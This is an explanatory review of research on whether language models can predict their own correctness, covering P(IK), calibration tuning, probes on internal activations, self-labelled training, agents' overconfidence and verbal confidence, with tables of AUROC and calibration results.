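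The model learns a fraction from the repeated labels, even though each label is either right or wrong. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic scoring rule, so for the question with 20 right answers out of 30, the loss is lowest when the head outputs 2/3, the observed success rate. That rate is an estimate, with a typical sampling error of about 0.09. The researchers used an unusually large batch of 7,680 items per training step, which they found important because the labels were so noisy.

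Kadavath et al. also considered having the model write its prediction as a percentage. They hoped this would carry over better to new tasks when the prompt included examples, but they saw no major gains in early experiments, so they kept the output head.

On new TriviaQA questions, the larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated. To test whether the skill carried over to other tasks, the researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone, and another on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions from GitHub. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

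| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right, so even a perfect prediction of the success rate would not get a Brier score of 0. If the model succeeds 60% of the time and P(IK) is exactly 0.6, the question adds a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

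After training on trivia alone, the model predicted better than chance whether it could answer questions in every other task, with all AUROCs above 0.5. The arithmetic results are striking because trivia questions contain little that would obviously help predict whether a model can multiply three-digit numbers. Transfer also improved with model size.

Calibration transferred much less well, and on most of the new tasks the predictions were too low. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia predicted a low probability of knowing the answer to nearly every question, including the many it could answer. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get from always predicting 0.5.

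Training on all four tasks largely fixed this, but LAMBADA was one of those tasks and so no longer tested generalization. GSM8K is a fairer test of the broader training because neither version of the model had trained on it. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration improved, though the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model failed most of the problems.

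### Source texts and hints

P(IK) also changes with what the prompt contains. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The model's P(IK) training had used only bare questions, so it included no examples of a relevant article making a question easier. Across the TriviaQA questions, adding the matching article raised the average P(IK). Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

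A second experiment gave the model worked solutions, cut off at different points, as hints for GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as the hint included more of the solution, and it rose more consistently in the version of the model trained on four tasks.

The researchers also tried misleading hints. Solutions that led to a wrong answer gave lower P(IK) than correct ones, but still partly misled the model. Solutions to a different problem lowered P(IK). These results fit the view that P(IK) depends on whether the information needed for an answer is available, either in the prompt or from the model's training. They count against the idea that it depends only on the question's topic.

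### What P(IK) has to do with knowledge

Although P(IK) is named for "I know", it predicts success, whether that success comes from knowledge or luck. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed this out to Kadavath and colleagues with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. Of these numbers, 74 are composite, so a model that picks one at random, without knowing what "composite" means, will be right about three quarters of the time. Its correct P(IK) is therefore about 0.75, and the scoring above would count the question as known.

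A deeper doubt is whether P(IK) reflects the model's own knowledge. Some questions are hard for everybody, so a system that had only learned to recognise obscure questions would predict most models' failures quite well without any information about what a particular model knows.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of ordinary web text. The researchers trained each to predict its own success on TriviaQA and then looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

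| Questions | Model A's mean prediction | Model B's mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

A and B each give higher P(IK) values to the questions they can answer themselves. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, they should agree about which set of questions is easier. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

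In another experiment, the researchers trained each model on the other's results. A and B predicted A's success equally well (both had an AUROC of 0.863), but B predicted its own success better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). They called these results "mixed but encouraging".

Later work shows that the question alone can help predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a predictor of whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its input was the output of a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers but stores very few facts. The predictor had no access to Llama's internal state, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of factual questions.

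Such a predictor can exploit several shortcuts. A model may be better at some subjects than others, and yes/no questions are easy to get right by guessing. Some answer keys list only one of several correct answers, which makes whole types of question look harder than they are.

Seo and colleagues compared this predictor with one that used Llama's internal state. On ParaRel, a set of questions built from templates, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.826 and the internal-state predictor had 0.888. They then put different subjects in the training and test data, so that knowing which subjects Llama was weak in no longer helped, and the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. Most of the original performance came from the question, but the internal state still helped, and it helped more on subjects the predictors hadn't been trained on.

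A small embedding model is a weak baseline, however, because another full-sized language model has much more information about which questions are hard. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. This particular comparison is weak evidence for that, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either model.

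The most careful test comes from Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the question whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read the activations of a different model of similar size. On complete test sets, the probes that read the other model's activations usually predicted correctness just as well.

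The researchers suspected this happened because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A probe can then predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

The researchers therefore looked only at questions where the two models differed, as Kadavath and colleagues had. On the factual datasets TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a model's own activations now gave a higher AUROC for all four models tested, by 0.015 to 0.034 on average over the layers. They gave no advantage on MATH, a set of competition problems. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, where the researchers think the model retrieves facts from memory.

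This pattern makes sense because whether a model retained a particular fact from training depends partly on the model, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. P(IK) seems to measure mostly question difficulty, and a little self-knowledge on factual questions.

Evidence about models' self-knowledge in general is also divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studied how models behave rather than whether they answer correctly, gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict more of it. Another model given the same record predicted better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19 for the model predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same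 answers. A model's explanations may thus reveal something about it even if it is not good at forecasting its own behaviour.

### Predictions from internal activations

A user who only wants calibrated confidence doesn't need to know whether a prediction comes from self-knowledge or from recognising hard questions, as long as the questions stay similar. If they change, the source matters, because a model that recognises hard questions in one collection may not recognise them in another.

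Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with a much simpler version of P(IK) that leaves the model unchanged. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, averaged them separately over the questions it got right and those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. The score only ranks questions, so turning it into a calibrated probability would need a separate correction.

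They compared it with a predictor that used only an embedding of the question text and with the model's own stated confidence. The first two methods trained on TriviaQA alone. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested:

| Test | Activations | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
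| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

For the five smaller models, the question text did better than activations on TriviaQA itself. On the other factual sets, activations nearly always did better, so the information in them transfers better than surface features of the question. Training on as few as 160 questions gave robust results. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also had especially low scores, although the prompt had asked for an answer.

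The comparison shows that the method Kadavath and colleagues applied to closed models in 2022 also works on open ones, at least for facts. On GSM8K, the method performed close to chance for all six models, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. The comparison doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the activations of a different language model might have transferred equally well.

That failure is largely one of transfer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, and most reached an AUROC above 0.7. On competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results, the probes predicted the human ratings much better (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The predictions of the model's success were still a better guide to its failures than the human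 ratings were, so they reflected more than how hard people find the problems.

### Fewer graded answers

P(IK) needs many questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect for new subjects. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, replaced most of them with labels that the model can produce itself. Their method, EliCal, has two stages:

1. For each of about 560,000 questions, the model writes one main answer and 20 sampled ones. The share of samples that agree with the main answer is the label, and the model learns to predict it from the question. Nobody needs to know the right answer.
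2. For 1,000 questions with known answers, the label is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The model continues its training on these.

In both stages, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Training leaves the original weights fixed and changes only an output head and a small set of added weights, so the model's answers stay the same.

The researchers tested it on five sets of questions like those in training and five from other collections. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

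| Method | Graded questions | AUROC, familiar sets | AUROC, new sets | ECE, familiar sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling confidence | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| First stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The first stage alone nearly matches sampling confidence, but needs no sampled answers once training is over. Adding 1,000 graded questions then brings the AUROC close to the 0.862 and 0.858 that the researchers got by training on all 560,000 questions with grades. The final results were practically the same when the first stage used two sampled answers per question instead of the main experiment's 20, presumably because the noise in single labels averages out over so many questions.

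Graded answers remain necessary because a model can be consistently wrong. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, sampling confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, and EliCal raised it to 0.821. Some of that gain may come from learning which types of question the model usually gets wrong, the shortcut that Seo and colleagues measured.

Agreement among sampled answers can also be low when the model is right. A model that understands composite numbers could answer Evans's question with 4, 51 or 90 and be correct every time. Kadavath and colleagues found that variety among sampled programs became a less reliable sign of failure as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

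The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B, where EliCal with 1,000 graded questions reached 0.795 on the familiar sets, compared with 0.774 for sampling confidence. The new sets were also fairly similar to the training data, since both came mostly from Wikipedia. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format was new to the model, EliCal did better than training on graded answers alone, even when that training used all 560,000.

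### Models that reason or act for a long time

Predicting success from the question gets harder when the model reasons at length before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers each time. Accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the AUROC of their simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the information was present but couldn't be extracted with the simple probe. But the flexible probe did worse than the simple one at predicting the success rate over single answers.

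Some loss is expected because a long chain of reasoning can go right or wrong in ways that the question doesn't determine. One remedy is to make the prediction after the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read a model's activations 48 tokens into its reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758 on replies that had not yet stated an answer, according to a filter. This figure is rough because the test included only 45 incorrect answers, and the filter missed 15 replies that had already given an answer in a format it didn't recognize.

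Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have the most to gain from knowing in advance what they can do. Most research on them asks the model for a probability of success, without the training that P(IK) receives. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within Anthropic's Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

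Overconfidence persists in more recent models. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. All of them predicted more success than they achieved. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, overestimated its success by an average of 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

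## Kapoor et al.: fine-tuning on graded answers

P(True) needs no training but is often badly calibrated, and P(IK) is predicted before there is an answer to check. Kapoor and colleagues trained open models to read a question and a proposed answer and output P(correct), the probability that the answer is right. They call this calibration tuning. Their models are now old and small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, but later work on newer models supports most of their conclusions.

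### What prompting achieves without training

The researchers first measured how reliable confidence estimates were without fine-tuning, using Meta's LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models and Mistral 7B. They tested the models on MMLU questions, both with the usual lettered options and without them.

On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones well, and it worked better in more accurate models. For open-ended questions, Kapoor et al. used perplexity, which corrects for an answer's length but not its phrasing. Perplexity generally did not predict correctness, and it was no more useful in stronger models.

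They also tried two prompts. One is a version of the true/false question behind P(True), without examples, and the other asks the model to write a probability between 0 and 1. On open-ended MMLU, the ECE of these prompts did not improve as the models became more accurate. AUROC improved slightly, but even the best prompted model stayed far behind the worst fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because the fine-tuned models learned from thousands of graded examples and the prompts contained none. Kadavath and colleagues got reasonably good calibration from P(True) by putting 20 labelled examples in the prompt. The result therefore shows that simply asking a model is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a prompt with graded examples could work.

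Kapoor and colleagues also give a reason not to expect much from asking a model how confident it is. Language models learn to imitate what people write, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. A model that imitated them perfectly would copy their overconfidence. This argument applies to judgments that a model expresses in words, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that base models have calibrated probabilities for their own answers.

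### How calibration tuning works

The method has three steps:

1. The model answers each question, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. A grader labels the answer as correct or incorrect. For multiple-choice questions a program checks the letter. For open-ended questions GPT-3.5 Turbo compares the answer with the reference answer.
3. The model trains on the graded examples to predict the label from the question and the answer.

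The researchers compared three ways of doing the last step:

- **Probe:** The model itself stays frozen. A small neural network reads its last-layer activations after it has processed the question and answer, and outputs P(correct).
- **LoRA:** The same small network produces the output, but training also changes the model.
- **LoRA + Prompt:** There is no extra network. The prompt asks in words whether the answer is correct and offers "i" for no and "ii" for yes, so P(correct) comes from the probabilities of those two labels. This adapts the P(True) prompt.

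LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. The researchers set the rank r to 8, so A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns. Together, A and B contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W, and training adjusts only these. The constant α, set to 32, controls how strongly BA affects the result. Removing BA restores the original model exactly.

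Comparing the probe with LoRA shows whether a small network can use the model's existing activations to predict whether an answer is correct, or whether the model has to change how it processes the text. Comparing the two LoRA versions shows whether it helps to ask the question in words.

### The penalty that keeps the model near its starting point

Training the two LoRA versions minimises a loss with two parts:

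loss = −log P(correct label) + κ × D(original, tuned)

The first part is the logarithmic scoring rule. The second part penalises the tuned model for giving the answer's tokens different probabilities from those the original model gives them. The constant κ sets the weight of this penalty.

The published results label the penalty "KL", after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

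KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p/m)

The appendix defines the penalty as a related quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the original distribution p and the tuned distribution q with their average m:

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and at most log 2. The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In one direction, it heavily penalizes the tuned model for giving almost no probability to something the original model gave meaningful probability. In the other, it lets the tuned model concentrate on just one of the original model's options. The researchers tried both directions and chose Jensen–Shannon because it performed better.

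Adding the penalty lowered the average ECE of six models from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. The penalty therefore brought the confidences much closer to the models' actual accuracy but only slightly improved how well they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

The length of training may explain this. The models trained for 10,000 steps on 32 examples at a time, or about 16 passes through 20,000 examples. A model trained on the same labels that many times can memorise them and become overconfident on new questions, as image classifiers do. A penalty on drift would limit this. Xiao and colleagues later trained similar judges with ordinary cross-entropy for only one pass and got an ECE below 0.04 without such a penalty. Their result fits the explanation, though they had picked the batch size for good calibration and tested on questions much like those in training.

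### The training data

The roughly 20,000 training examples came from 16 public datasets, including science exams, reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and mathematical word problems. MMLU was not among them, so all results on MMLU involve some transfer. The researchers held out another 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They tuned LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat or instruction-following version of each.

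GPT-3.5 Turbo grades the answers used for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned model learns to predict those grades, including the mistaken ones. The ECE cannot reveal this problem because it is calculated from the same grader's labels. The model's confidence could match those labels perfectly and still be miscalibrated by human standards.

### Results on MMLU

Kapoor and colleagues compared the three trained versions with the two prompts, with sampling, and, on multiple-choice questions, with the probabilities of the answer letters. For sampling, they drew ten answers and had another language model identify those that meant the same as the main answer. They measured confidence as the matching answers' share of the ten answers' total probability, after adjusting for length. Counting the matching answers instead gave very similar values.

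On multiple-choice questions, even the probe beat the methods without training. Open-ended questions were harder, and good results there required both LoRA and the question in words. The methods without training failed in different ways:

- Sampling could be well calibrated, but it was very weak at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- Verbal confidence ranked the answers about as well as the weaker trained versions, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

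The first result is surprising, because Ni and colleagues found sampling to be the best training-free method on factual questions. Kapoor and colleagues say that they chose their sampling settings arbitrarily because a search would have taken too much computation. They also drew only ten answers, against twenty in the later study. Their comparison may therefore understate how well sampling works. Sampling is still much slower, since the trained judge needs to read each answer only once. The second result may partly reflect the temperature, which Kapoor and colleagues fitted on questions from the training collection and not on MMLU.

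The tuned models' average AUROC of 0.716 is useful but not impressive. However, unlike raw answer probabilities, the judges' confidence did not vary consistently with the length of the reference answer.

### How many graded examples are enough

Grading answers is expensive in specialised subjects, so the researchers also trained on smaller sets, down to 200 examples. Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples beat both the true/false prompt and sampling on open-ended MMLU, averaged over three chat models. More data helped further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples, and 1,000 worked almost as well as 20,000.

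Ni and colleagues got less encouraging results with small training sets. On familiar kinds of questions, training on 1,000 graded questions alone did no better than sampling, and far worse than training on all 560,000.

A difference between the two tasks probably explains much of this. Ni's predictor is given only the question, so it has to learn from the grades which questions the model tends to fail. Kapoor's judge is also given the answer and can compare that answer with what it learned in pretraining, so the graded examples mostly need to teach it to report the result. Kapoor and colleagues' largest training set was also far smaller than Ni's, so their flattening curve doesn't rule out large gains from hundreds of thousands of examples.

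### New subjects, formats and tasks

A confidence method is much more useful if it keeps working on questions unlike those in its training data. Kapoor and colleagues tested four kinds of change.

The training data contained almost no social science, which in MMLU covers government, economics and sociology. The LoRA + Prompt version still did about as well on social science questions as on science and humanities questions.

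**Format.** Models trained on multiple-choice questions were tested on judging open-ended answers, and vice versa. The fine-tuned models often beat the untrained prompt even after this switch. Transferring from multiple choice to open-ended was harder. The probe failed at it, but LoRA + Prompt beat even a probe trained directly on open-ended questions.

**Questions without an answer.** Kapoor et al. used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer. LoRA + Prompt was calibrated on the ordinary questions and gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than the prompt without training did. This is encouraging because its training focused on questions with a single known answer. But unanswerable questions may be easy to recognise from their wording, so the result is weak evidence about questions that merely look answerable.

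**Programming.** There were no programming tasks in the training data. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from the website LeetCode, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test case. The table compares the untrained true/false prompt with LoRA + Prompt:

| Model | Correct out of 62 | ECE, untrained | ECE, tuned | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
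| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Tuning improved AUROC for all three models but ECE for only one. Because so few solutions were correct, an ECE around 0.5 must reflect severe overconfidence. LLaMA-2's AUROC of 0.800 is based on only two correct programs, so the Mistral rows are better evidence.

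P(IK) and a larger test by Xiao and colleagues showed the same pattern. They trained a judge on answers to MMLU questions and applied it to TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, nearly the same as the 0.895 of a judge trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other judge. When they fitted a correction on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, the ECE fell to 0.031.

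A trained judge applied to a new kind of question will therefore probably rank answers reasonably well but give inaccurate probabilities. Grading a few hundred answers from the new task can fix most of the error in the probabilities.

### What the judge learns

Kapoor and colleagues consider two explanations for how a model can learn to judge answers from only a thousand examples. The model might check whether the answer fits the question, or it might only learn which topics tend to produce wrong answers. They compare the second to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language. Someone who can recognise languages by their sound and knows the friend's error rate in each can guess quite well without understanding a word.

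To distinguish between the explanations, Kapoor et al. replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong answer options but kept the original labels. For instance, if the model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, the new training example would pair the question with an answer such as "Sydney", still labelled correct. The answer no longer helps predict the label, so the model can learn to predict it only from the question.

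A judge trained this way did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but significantly worse than one trained on the real answers. The gains from calibration tuning therefore come partly from recognising difficult questions and partly from checking the answer.

The researchers also trained classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI and from the small model sBERT. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as the probe on LLaMA-2's or Mistral's own activations. A frozen model's last layer therefore seems to give a small classifier little information about correctness beyond what any decent text embedding would provide.

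Xiao and colleagues later broke the problem into finer steps, giving judges only the question, then the question with the letter the model had chosen, and then the model's full reply. The judges predicted correctness substantially more accurately at each step. The last gain means that the wording of a reply carries information beyond the answer itself, because a model may write more hesitantly when it is about to be wrong. A judge that relies on such cues could lose accuracy if developers trained the model to sound equally sure every time.

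### Judging another model's answers

A judge that works partly by checking answers can be a different model from the one that wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers and found that Mistral had a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 did when judging its own. They concluded that what these judges learn is probably not specific to one model.

Kapoor et al. present this as a disagreement with Kadavath et al., whom they read as suggesting that models are best at judging their own answers. But Kadavath et al.'s P(True) experiments mainly showed that larger models judge better and that smaller models' answers are easier to judge. The small advantage for self-prediction came from the P(IK) experiments, in which the model sees only the question.

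These results are compatible because the two tasks call for different knowledge. Knowing about Australia helps a model judge whether "Sydney" is the capital, and a model that knows more is a better judge of anyone's answers. A model predicting whether LLaMA-2 will get the question right benefits from knowing something about LLaMA-2. Mistral's success is good evidence that outside judges can work but weak evidence against self-knowledge, because a judge's greater knowledge could outweigh any advantage LLaMA-2 has from judging itself.

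Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with much larger models and found support for this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers on MMLU. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both sets. It also knew more of the material, with 83.5% accuracy against Llama's 78.3%. When the judges saw only the questions, the two were about equally good.

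Self-prediction still shows no visible advantage, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found a small one. The results of Ashuach and colleagues may explain this, since they found an advantage only on factual questions where the models differed, not on whole test sets.

Self-knowledge may matter more for predicting what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations kept their advantage even over explanations by stronger models. A stronger model has an advantage in judging whether an answer is true, but that does not necessarily help it explain why another model gave that answer.

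### One judge for many models

Kapoor and colleagues suggested that one strong model could estimate confidence for many others, including closed ones that outsiders cannot fine-tune. Xiao and colleagues built such a model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU replies from eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, each reply labeled with the model's name. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of Qwen3-8B on replies from a single model.

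They then tested the shared judge on two models whose answers it had never seen, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the larger Qwen3-32B:

| Source of confidence | ECE, Phi-3-mini | AUROC, Phi-3-mini | ECE, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own P(True), untrained | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Judge trained on that model's answers | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Judge trained on eight other models' answers | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

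The shared judge matched or beat the specialised judge in AUROC, and it was well calibrated even though its training data included no answers from either model. For Qwen3-32B, which is four times the judge's size, the judge mainly improved calibration, since P(True) already ranked the model's answers well.

The shared judge even did better on Qwen3-8B's own answers than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. Some of this advantage may come from training on eight times as many graded replies. But training on other models' replies evidently did no harm, which would be odd if good judgment depended mainly on introspection. Removing the name attached to each reply also made little difference, lowering AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 when the judges saw only the question and the chosen letter.

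Training also fixed the poor calibration of P(True) on Spider, the test of writing database queries. Training a judge on Llama-3.1-8B's queries cut the ECE from 0.352 to 0.028, while AUROC rose only from 0.891 to 0.901.

### Separate weights for answering and judging

In calibration tuning, the model answers with its original weights, then estimates the probability that its answer is correct with the LoRA weights added. The method therefore can't make the answers worse, but it also doesn't change how the model produces them. The original weights produce the same answer whether the confidence estimate is later 0.95 or 0.20, and a low estimate has no effect unless a program or a person acts on it.

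Kapoor and colleagues call this a limitation and would prefer a single model that answers and gives its confidence without switching weights. They expect that to be difficult because training would change the model's answers, so the grades collected at the start would no longer apply.

With separate weights, the simplest way to use the confidence is to have a rule outside the model, rather than the model itself, withhold answers whose confidence is below some threshold. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama3-70B's answers, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of the answers shown would be wrong. They compared coverage, the share of questions that still received an answer. Coverage was 30.0% higher with the shared judge than with Llama's own probabilities, and 10.8% higher than with a judge trained only on Llama.

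### What people do with the confidence

The other option is to show the confidence to the user. Kapoor and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 181 participants in the United States, about 20 for each version. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most versions, they saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct and a confidence score from the untrained prompt, a tuned model, or a random number generator.

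The researchers had first used answers from GPT-3.5, selected so that the model was strong in three subjects and weak in mathematics. Participants accepted nearly all of its suggestions, which was reasonable given how often it was right. Mistral's answers gave participants more reason to consider whether to accept each one.

People agreed with the model more often when its tuned confidence was high and less often when it was low. They generally did not adjust their decisions to random confidence values. The untrained prompt's values were too close together to help them much. Several participants described their own cut-offs. One became very sceptical when confidence was below 50%, and another began to check the answer below 45%. A third relied on the model regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer.

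Average accuracy was about the same whichever kind of confidence people saw, though the participants who scored lowest benefited most clearly. Getting any help from the model made a much bigger difference than the kind of confidence shown with it.

Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could work out which confidence scores were worth following. Users outside an experiment rarely get that feedback, so they might follow random scores for longer, or gain more from good ones.

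The study can't show that calibration itself helped. The confidences from the untrained prompt failed because they hardly varied, which is a problem of discrimination. Confidences that ranked the answers well but were all 20 points too high might have been just as useful, especially since participants could set their own cut-offs and revise them as they went.

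## Training models to state a calibrated confidence

Kapoor and colleagues would have preferred a single model that both answers and gives its confidence. Verbal confidence offers this without requiring the user to have the model's token probabilities. But models without special training usually state numbers that are much too high.

### Asking for a number

Three early studies seem to disagree about how well calibrated verbal confidence is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy on similar questions as the target. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the verbal confidence of models trained with human feedback was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024)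 found that models are overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises these findings, which are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Lin and colleagues trained their model to state a confidence. Tian and colleagues compared verbal confidence with a weak baseline, probabilities that post-training had probably made too extreme. Xiong and colleagues compared verbal confidence with the models' accuracy.

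Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tested several of these approaches on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets about 60% of TriviaQA questions right:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number, asked for directly | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| A number after step-by-step reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 |
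| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |

Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for several guesses, produced better-calibrated confidence than the model's token probabilities, as they had reported, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.16. When the prompt asked only for a number from 0 to 10, the model mostly answered 8 or higher, which is the overconfidence Xiong and colleagues described. The token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any of the verbal methods did, so the best method depends on the measure used.

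### Current models on very hard questions

More recent calibration figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard based on 2,500 expert-level questions collected by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. This error can't be lower than the ECE for the same groups, and it is higher when the gaps differ in size, so the two are not directly comparable.

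The table includes each model's error rate for comparison, since constant certainty would produce a calibration error of about that size:

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 54% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 56% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 59% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 64% | 47% |
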